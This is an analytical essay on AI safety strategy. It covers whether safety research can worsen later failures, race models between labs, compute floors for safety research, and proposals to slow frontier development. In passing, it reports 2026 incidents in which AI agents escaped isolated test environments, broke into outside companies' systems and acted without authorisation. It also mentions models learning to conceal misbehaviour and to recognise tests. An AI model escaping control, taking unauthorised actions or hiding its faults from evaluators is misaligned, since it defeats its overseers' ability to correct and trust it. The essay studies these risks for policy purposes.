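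Certainty is not essential to the argument. Suppose an unsafe system would surely fail early and do 10 units of damage, while a safer system would fail later with probability *p* and do 1,000 units. Safety work reduces the expected damage only if

$$1{,}000\,p < 10, \qquad \text{or } p < 1\%$$

If *p* is 5%, the expected damage is 50, five times as much as without any safety work.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. An optimist thinks safety can improve faster than the danger grows, so that *p* becomes tiny. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures always depend on fallible people and equipment. They add that each further step towards perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it increased the danger, the balance would still fluctuate,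 and one bad moment could be enough to cause a disaster.

These are good reasons to doubt that *p* will be tiny, but they don't show that it can't be. Several fallible safeguards can be much more reliable than one. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail only one time in 1,000. But safeguards are hard to make independent, because a capable agent might find a way round all of them at once.

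Mitigation, such as resilience measures, limits the damage after a failure. Cappelen and colleagues argue that it depends on the same fallible people, and that nobody can undo a death. They add that mitigation could make the timing of a failure less predictable. Suppose damage grows with the square of time, so that a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely to come in year 2 or year 8, the average date is the same but the average damage is 34 units. They don't object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs, and they admit that some measures make a failure both less likely and less harmful. Monitoring is one such measure, because it can help people catch an agent's mistakes early and shut the agent down.

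Holists consider the effects of safety research beyond the first failure. They suggest that a bigger failure might teach people more, or that the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. They also suggest that a catastrophe might be inevitable, in which case safety measures would at least save lives in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one failure worse, they will make every later failure worse too, and that the benefits are speculative. They doubt that anyone can be sure a catastrophe is inevitable, and they add that AI may attract more funding if it seems safe, which would bring the catastrophe forward. But they concede that the argument from inevitability complicates the question.

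It does more than that, because the early failure may not be the only one. Let *q* be the chance that the 1,000-unit disaster still happens after a small early failure. Without safety work, the expected damage is then 10 + 1,000*q*, and safety work reduces it if

$$p < q + 1\%$$

If people learn nothing from the early failure, *q* may be close to 100%, and safety work is worthwhile for almost any value of *p*. The 1% threshold is right only if *q* is zero, meaning the early failure leads people to stop or to solve the problem for good. If the early failure halves the chance of an otherwise certain disaster, safety work is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 51%.

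The third premise is also open to doubt. A commenter on the forum LessWrong observed that people seem to be rushing ahead even without promising alignment methods. If developers will proceed with or without safety research, withholding it protects no one. Another commenter complained that the paper overlooks a pause in AI development, which some campaigners regard as the main safety measure. A pause is meant to stop developers from taking the risk at all. Gan assumes that safety research produces lasting knowledge, which lowers the hazard (the monthly chance of a catastrophe) at every later stage. In that case *p* would keep falling as the knowledge built up.

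### Do early failures stay small, and do people learn from them?

An early failure might not be small. Someone could use a model far weaker than superintelligence to help make a pathogen, and Covid-19 shows how much damage a pandemic can do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) puts the Covid-19 death toll at 15 million to 35 million.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, so it was far too small to count as a failure in the philosophers' sense, but it is still useful evidence about how people react. OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, called the attack "a warning shot" in an interview for *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026). In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's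 chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him.

More failures came to light that month. *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which supposedly isolated security tests had led to unauthorised activity on real systems. Google then announced that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to the chronology in Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026).

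Google's incident happened two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public could not learn from it in time. In May, OpenAI's staff also saw an agent using a message board but did not recognise the danger. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what to report, when and how. People can also draw the wrong lesson from an incident they do hear about. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the July attack steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A near miss can frighten people, but *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* notes that they can also take it as proof that nothing bad happened.

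*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions an early failure would have to meet to bring about an effective response. Among other things, it would have to be sudden and surprising, leave enough time to act, be clearly the fault of AI, and turn people against further AI development. A pandemic might fail because nobody could prove that AI had helped to cause it, and a cyberattack might lead governments to buy more AI for defence. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, the world is likely to respond to a serious warning minimally or in a way that backfires. Both support acting now instead of waiting for a disaster. Covid-19 supports their doubts about how the world would respond, since governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

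The reaction to the July attack suggests that people learn something from small failures, though probably not enough to bring *q* close to zero. Much of what they learned depended on safety research. The outside investigators could explain the attack because the agents had written down their reasoning and the investigators knew how to study it. With less safety research, people would probably notice fewer small failures and understand them less well, which would make *q* higher.

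The climbing argument is more convincing against safety measures that hide a problem without solving it, such as training that teaches a model to conceal its misbehaviour. These measures remove the small failures that would have warned people but leave a large one possible. Some critics make this complaint about RLHF. Christiano replies that developers can still train models without RLHF to study their faults, and that superficial problems rarely force people to look for deep solutions. The first point is sound as long as somebody does those studies.

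### False reassurance

Visible safety work might also lead people to release AI systems sooner or give those systems more power. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered this objection in 2022. They thought a more obvious problem was that many companies had no credible safety effort, but they advised the field to guard against a false sense of security in the future.

The 2026 incidents provide some evidence that trusting safeguards can make labs less careful. OpenAI ran its agents with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to be "highly isolated", according to Ortutay and colleagues. Anthropic also believed that its tests were isolated. Both companies would presumably have been more careful if they had known the agents could get out. These cases show that engineers can trust a particular safeguard too much, but they are much weaker evidence that safety research as a whole makes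 companies, customers or governments careless.

High safety scores can mislead people too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases where the system failed. An average describes typical use, but an attacker can look for a prompt that makes the system fail and use it repeatedly. Labs could reduce the risk of false reassurance by describing the failures as prominently as the score.

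But safety research often makes people less confident in AI systems. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, and evidence that models can recognise tests gives people a reason to distrust good results. Researchers could find out whether safety research raises or lowers confidence overall by describing the same AI system to two groups of buyers or officials, showing only one group its safety results, and comparing how much access each group would give it.

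## How should a lab divide its resources between safety and capability?

A frontier lab has to divide its chips among safety research, capability research and serving customers. A lab left to itself may do too little safety research even if its managers fear a catastrophe as much as anyone, because they also fear that a less careful rival will overtake them.

### Why competition pushes safety down

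*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

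A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and *e* are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. Both teams start at a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.008. But its AI also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so it loses about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have a reason to cut. They keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut of 0.01 would both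 be about 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at 0.8.

With *n* teams, the level at which they stop is

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Five teams would stop at 0.2, which makes a disaster 80% likely. Each of them wins only one time in five, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness.

The result depends heavily on enmity. If *e* were 0.5 instead of 1, two teams would choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams would fall to 60%. An enmity of 1 seems high for companies whose staff would suffer from a disaster but could live quite well if a rival succeeded. Armstrong and colleagues also find, to their surprise, that information about capability makes the race more dangerous. If both teams in the example knew their own capability, the risk would rise from 50% to 67%, because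 a team that knows it is weak has more reason to skimp on safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In this model, more of the industry's resources go to speed when there are more firms. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below that threshold and more dangerous when it is above.

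*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also lead a firm to hold back a release in order to learn from its rivals' experiments. It finds a race to the bottom more likely when firms use similar technology, as today's frontier labs arguably do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little experimental evidence from a two-player game, in which falling behind led to unsafe development. A game is weak evidence about how a company's board would behave, but the finding fits the fear of being overtaken that labs describe.

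### What shares have people proposed?

One way to resist this pressure is to fix safety's share of resources in advance. In *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that the American government require frontier labs to use at least 25% of their compute for safety research or donate it to safety non-profits.

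These are shares of different things. To compare them, imagine a lab with 100 units of compute that uses 55 for research of all kinds and 45 for customers:

| Proposal | What it is a share of | Units for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate of its own use in one week of July 2026, for comparison | 6% of research compute | 3 |
| Bengio, Hinton and others | At least a third of research budgets | 18 |
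| OpenAI's pledge | 20% of all compute secured by July 2023 | 20 |
| AI Futures Project | At least 25% of all compute | 25 |

The comparison is rough, because research budgets also pay for salaries, and the one-third figure includes work on ethical use. The comparison also overstates OpenAI's pledge, which covered only the compute the company had already secured. If the lab's compute doubled every year, the 20 units would be 5% of the total after two years and just over 1% after four.

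In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the pledged compute, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised share. The episode is a reason to doubt voluntary commitments, particularly when outsiders can't see how a lab uses its chips.

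The AI Futures Project's plan would change a lab far more than the other two, because it also requires the lab to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The plan gives the 25% for safety research as an example and includes no calculation showing that it is better than 15% or 40%. No such minimum for safety research exists yet. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets aside no compute for safety research.

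Labs would also need better records before anyone could enforce a share. Anthropic told investors that it plans its compute as a single pool and does not assess it by individual workload. Its 6% estimate relied on staff labelling a week's work as best they could.

### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

A regulator enforcing a safety floor must stop labs from passing off capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find this very difficult, because labs know far more about their own work and most projects probably mix the two. It proposes a simpler rule: labs must publish all the code and results from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. Auditors with access to a lab's systems would mainly check that it had published the work.

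A lab could still use its safety compute to make its models more capable, but it would gain little if it had to publish the results. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and gives the lab a lead worth $30 million. The lab makes $20 million if it keeps the result secret. But if it has to publish, its rivals learn the same thing and the lead disappears, so the lab has spent $10 million to help them as much as itself.

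*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models competing labs, offers some theoretical support for this. In the model, if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. The AI Futures Project's rule is much narrower, since labs would keep the results of their ordinary capability research private and could go on competing with those. Gan adds that delayed publication would give a lab a head start for the length of the delay, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too.

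Publication could also make the safety research worse. A lab would be reluctant to use its newest algorithms in an experiment if it had to publish the code, so its researchers might study older systems that behave differently. Some results would also be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get a model to give instructions for making a pathogen. The AI Futures Project proposes letting labs withhold some kinds of code with prior approval, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would make sure that any capability gains were still published.

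The AI Futures Project would first require labs to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety research, because the details are hard to get right and a floor that low would do little harm if labs spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until the compute produced safety progress without much capability progress, then raise the floor to around 25%. Even then, the project assumes in its forecasts that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly, which would double the 5% the plan leaves for capability research.

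The main alternative to publication is to let labs keep their safety research private and have auditors assess it. The auditors would judge whether the work was really about safety and estimate how much the lab could gain from any capability insights, and the government would set the floor accordingly. Researchers could then study the newest models freely, but the auditors would have to make the judgements that publication is meant to avoid. The AI Futures Project leans towards publication but is not sure. Since the two methods fail in different ways, trying both while the floor is still low would make sense.

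The customer floor also has loopholes. A lab could have an outside company generate training data with the lab's model and sell it to the lab, so that capability work would count as customer service. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers.

### Who should give up the compute?

Gan's allocation model compares two ways a lab could give safety research more compute: taking it from customers or taking it from capability research. The model covers 18 months of rapid progress, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

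Gan divides the risk into two parts. One part builds up with time, because a model in use has repeated chances to escape control or to help someone do harm. The other comes with each advance, because nobody yet knows how a newly trained, stronger model will behave. Safety knowledge reduces both:

$$\text{hazard} = (\text{risk per month} + \text{risk per advance} \times \text{advances per month}) \times e^{-S}$$

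*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and the hazard halves each time *S* grows by about 0.69. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard to 36% of what it would otherwise be.

Slower progress can therefore raise or lower the risk. Suppose a stage of development carries a risk of 1% for each month the lab spends in it, plus 6% for the advance itself. The total is about 12% if the lab takes six months and about 18% if it takes twelve. But if the slower pace also gives researchers time to halve both risks, the twelve-month total falls to about 9%.

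If a lab takes compute for safety from customers, capability research stays on schedule, but people get less service in the meantime. If it takes the compute from capability research, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by about three days. In Gan's baseline, it also reduces the hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers, because safety researchers get more time as well as more chips.

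Gan asks whether customers lose less, for the same reduction in risk, if the compute comes from their current service or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays the end of the period, when that research no longer needs its half of the lab's compute. If customers could use all of that half immediately, the delay would deprive them of a great deal, so it is better for them to give up some service now. If they could use none of it, they would lose little from the delay, and capability research should give up compute too. Customers lose less by giving up service if they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the period ends. Below that, they lose less if the compute comes from capability research.

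That threshold is easily moved. If capability research already takes more than 64% of a lab's compute, slowing it slightly causes so little delay that it is a better source of extra safety compute than customers are, however much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from those figures that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the remaining 73% or more also includes free users and internal use, so research alone may be below 64%. One estimate puts research at about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, which is below 64%.

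The answer also depends on how much customers value extra service when they already have a lot. Under four assumptions about this, the break-even point ranges from 36.5% to 240%. A break-even point above 100% means that capability research should always give up compute, since customers can't use more than 100% of it. The 63.5% figure is therefore a poor basis for a rule covering every lab. The model does provide a list of things to find out about a particular lab, starting with how much of its compute goes to research and whether its customers are already short of service.

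The best source of compute also depends on the amount of safety research, because each further cut to customers' services hurts them more than the last. If society were willing to sacrifice about a third of customers' normal services during the 18 months, taking the compute from capability research would start to do less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the freed compute afterwards.

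### The case for spending early

Gan finds that extra safety research lowers the risk more if the lab does most of it early. In each of the three plans below that add safety research, customers lose the same total service, about two months of normal use, and capability research keeps its 50%.

| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No extra safety research | 5% throughout | 75% |
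| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Two stages | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage plan lowers it to 14%.

Safety research helps more when it is done early, because the knowledge gained reduces the hazard at every later stage. Knowledge gained near the end protects against very little. Customers also lose less when the lab diverts compute early, because it has fewer chips and weaker models then, so each percentage point of compute provides less service. Progress is slow at first, then speeds up so much that the second half takes only the last three months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the risk falls in those three months, when there is hardly any time left to learn.

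This fits awkwardly with a floor that starts at 5% and rises to 25%. The AI Futures Project has a practical reason to start low, since nobody has tested the publication rule. Running the trial well before the period of rapid progress would reconcile the two, because the higher floor would then be ready when that period begins.

Early spending would be less attractive if safety research became much easier later. In Gan's model, letting safety's share grow relative to customers' share could be worthwhile only if researchers' productivity more than tripled over the period, and even that might not be enough. Automated researchers could plausibly triple productivity, provided that people could check their work.

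### How much rests on assumptions?

None of these probabilities was measured. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. The 25% matches one forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan also assumes how the risk divides between time and advances.

The benefit of safety research is also largely an assumption. Gan set its productivity so that a one-year pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. That target comes from another of the AI Futures Project's example figures, which was about a different policy, a government limit on risk. The model's result that more safety research helps therefore follows from this assumption.

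Gan's own checks show how much depends on this. They use a constant safety share of 14.5%:

| Assumption about safety research | Risk with a 5% share | Risk with a 14.5% share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 58% |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87% | 77% |
| Research is a quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |

In the last row, nearly tripling the safety budget achieves almost nothing. Evidence on whether safety research works therefore matters far more to a lab's decision than the exact break-even point between customers and research.

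Some conclusions depend less on the starting risk. The twelve-stage plan removes about half of the total hazard whether the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, 25% or 5%. In the 5% case, the chance falls to 2.6%. The 63.5% threshold is also the same whatever the starting risk. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project is far too pessimistic could therefore accept Gan's advice about timing but expect smaller benefits from it.

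### How rivals would respond

Gan's allocation model has only one lab, and a regulator chooses how it uses its compute. In the race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs are in the same situation and each chooses its own speed. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner and a better chance of winning the market. As a result, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the hazard 33 times as much as three cooperating labs would require.

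That number partly reflects how Gan built the model. Gan chose the strength of competition to make racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, so the model can't show how fierce competition between real labs is. It is more useful for showing how labs might react to a rule.

Suppose a government made every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety and did nothing else. In the race model, the labs respond by moving all their remaining compute into capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 54%, but the faster race cancels part of the benefit. Reducing the number of labs from three to two, with safety still at 5% of compute, would lower the risk about as much.

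Real labs would not abandon their customers like this, because they need the revenue, which the model leaves out. But they could well cut back on customers to protect capability research, which is a good reason to pair a safety floor with a customer floor, as the AI Futures Project does. Reserving 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety leaves a lab only 5% for speeding up capability research.

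A lab that wants to do more safety research before any such rule exists has to guess how its rivals will respond. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable commitment to safety can lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's race model, when one lab holds back a little, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize for winning is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. Either way, one lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all labs.

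Such a lab could avoid falling behind in capability by taking the compute from what it uses to serve customers. It would lose revenue, and with it some of the money to buy chips later. Gan's models leave out this cost because Gan assumes that each lab's compute grows at the same rate whatever the lab does.

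## Should laws, a slowdown or stronger defences come first?

Some people who have spent years on safety research now want laws or a slowdown as well, because a lab achieves little by acting alone. Others would put defences first, because software companies and hospitals can strengthen their own without anyone else's agreement. Laws, a slowdown and defences can each do something that research can't, but a slowdown gains little if the research done in the extra time doesn't work, and defences don't protect against some of the worst failures.

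### Why some backers of research want a slowdown

Anthropic does a good deal of safety research, but in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such investment was no longer enough. He said labs also had to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". One reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build the next generation. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

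In Amodei's argument, a slowdown is valuable mostly for the research it allows. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about alignment problems. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it to advance alignment.

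The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks only for the tools to make a slowdown possible. It has gained signatures since July and now has 1,386, including those of Amodei and Meta AI's chief scientist. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, signed but warned that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require a risk assessment each time a lab started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model whose capabilities had grown without matching gains in safety. Labs would also have to wait,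 perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

Anthropic has taken some steps to slow down without waiting for a law. It will hold each new frontier model for 14 days before using it in capability research, and it has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more are following. Not all of them will do research, but technical safety research is such a small field that a slowdown at one lab can evidently enlarge it faster than most grants do.

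The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time the waiting periods would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians:

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research arrives | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

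The figures are very uncertain, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's postponement of a training run gains even less time. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

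### How much time would be enough?

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI systems.

America could not gain many years by pausing alone. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months. If American labs stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up, since much of its progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. Lifland therefore wants America to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused, American labs would resume work as slowly as they could without losing their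 lead.

Amodei and Lifland both want to slow down. They disagree mainly about how quickly safety research produces protection, which determines how long a slowdown has to be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through the arithmetic using a model in which a government makes two promises. It promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed about 1.6% per lab, or 4.9% for three labs together. It also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake.

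Like Gan's allocation model, this one covers 18 months of rapid progress towards AI that outperforms top human experts, so the limit on delay allows 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, and at that rate a catastrophe would occur after 11 days on average. The hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

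Gan assumes that a lab putting all its compute into safety research could halve the hazard every 2.9 months or so. Before rounding, the time needed is

$$5.84 \text{ halvings} \times 2.94 \text{ months} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}$$

At the assumed productivity, the research would take 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. If research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. No policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the assumed level.

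The same formula shows what a longer delay would allow:

| Longest delay | Time available | Lowest productivity that could work, as a share of Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0.96 |
| 1 year | 30 months | 0.57 |
| 5 years | 78 months | 0.22 |
| 10 years | 138 months | 0.12 |

A longer slowdown can make up for slow research, which is the best reason to want an international agreement. But if research produced no protection, no slowdown would be long enough to build the final system within the ceiling.

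These are minimum requirements, because a lab that puts all its compute into safety can't develop anything. Gan describes a policy that comes close. The lab does only safety research for 12 months, then develops its models at the original speed. By then it has four times as much compute, so the same capability research takes 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%, and safety research gets the rest. This works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan leaves open whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

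This leaves customers without service for 30 months. If the regulator could be confident that safety research was as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of it at the start would be enough. Customers would then lose about half their service over two years but only 4.1% over five. Better evidence that research works would therefore make a slowdown safer and reduce the service customers lose.

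Nobody has measured this productivity, so Gan chose it, as in the allocation model, to match the AI Futures Project's example figures. Gan also assumes that knowledge gained from early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models advanced, the year of learning would no longer be enough, even at the assumed productivity.

Gan's figures give a rough idea of what Amodei's proposed law might achieve. If its waiting period gained 3.5 to 5 months, all before the dangerous stages, they imply that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to around 60% at the usual level of safety research. That is a large benefit for a short delay, but the remaining risk is far from "very small". To make it very small, labs would need a longer slowdown, much more safety research during it, or a lower risk to begin with.

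In Gan's model, if safety research achieved nothing, reserving most compute for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. An early pause would still lower the chance by nearly five points, because the lab's compute would keep growing during the pause and the lab would then pass through the dangerous stages faster. Gan warns that this result would not hold if danger rose more than proportionally with the speed of progress.

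### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied AI risk for more than two decades, wants the race to superintelligence to stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that developers cannot choose what goals their AI systems acquire in training. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use the world's resources for its own purposes, and nobody would survive to correct the mistake. In Gan's terms, they think safety research is so unproductive at this level that developers can stay under the ceiling only by not building the final system.

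Soares believes AI could cause human extinction within a decade and has not paid into a retirement account for the past ten years, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026). This shows that he is sincere but doesn't establish that AI poses that risk.

The events of 2026 offer better evidence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point out that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but the public didn't hear about it until the end of July and learned in August that it was much worse than OpenAI had first implied. This supports their view that labs can lose control of agents and be slow to disclose it. It is much weaker evidence that nobody could ever align a superintelligence, because people regained control of the agents.

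Others reach the same conclusion from uncertainty alone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, not just slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. If six more generations of models led to a system that nobody could stop, the waits would total 84 days.

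The driving comparison works well against a plan to slow down without learning anything. It is less fair to Amodei, who expects research during the slowdown to show where the danger lies. But it still puts the burden of proof on him, because anyone who continues developing AI needs some evidence that the dangers are becoming easier to see.

MIRI is also trying to persuade the public, and in November it launched a campaign with a video for cinemas. Its chief executive said that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence. A forum user who described the campaign in *rcc's Shortform* (2026) complained that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to act without waiting for another warning. This is sensible advice for anyone who already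 supports a ban, because people may draw the wrong lesson from a warning or get none in time.

A halt would reduce the need for some safety research but create a need for other kinds. Governments would need ways to detect hidden data centres and to check that the known ones were only serving customers. The AI Futures Project thinks that without these, countries might have to shut down most of their AI chips to prove they had stopped. People would also need a way to decide when it was safe to start again.

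### What a long delay would cost

Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that other people's parents will die in the same way during any delay.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose powerful AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, about the number expected from a 0.4% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. By this rough measure, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

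Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's example, in which the chance of disaster starts at 75%, should welcome the first year of delay and probably several more. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% should oppose even one year, unless it removed nearly all the risk. To be worthwhile, a ten-year halt would have to lower the risk by almost four percentage points. The calculation ignores future generations, who would favour a longer delay. It also assumes that cures would reach everyone immediately, which overstates the harm of delay.

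Amodei also objects that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a good argument against a long American halt if other countries carry on, but it applies less to a short slowdown or an international agreement. The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would slow China too, because the models Chinese companies copy would be less advanced. American labs also can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so if they race ahead before their security improves, China may soon steal the results.

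If countries kept making chips during a long agreement to slow AI development, without using them to develop AI, they would build up a great deal of spare computing power. AI could then advance very quickly if the agreement collapsed. Making sure that nobody can leave suddenly therefore matters more the longer a slowdown lasts.

### Could one lab stop by itself?

If no agreement is possible, a worried lab could still stop on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) opposes this in *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades but, as a backup, wants labs that take alignment seriously to stay ahead of the others. Just before superintelligence, these labs would stop together for as long as their lead lasted to do alignment research with the help of very advanced AI systems. If the careful labs closed down now, or their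 careful employees left, nobody could carry out the backup plan.

Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it is hardly a safety plan, because it has the same practical effect as plain acceleration. Either way, he says, people who believe they are the good guys build the dangerous system as fast as possible so that nobody worse gets there first.

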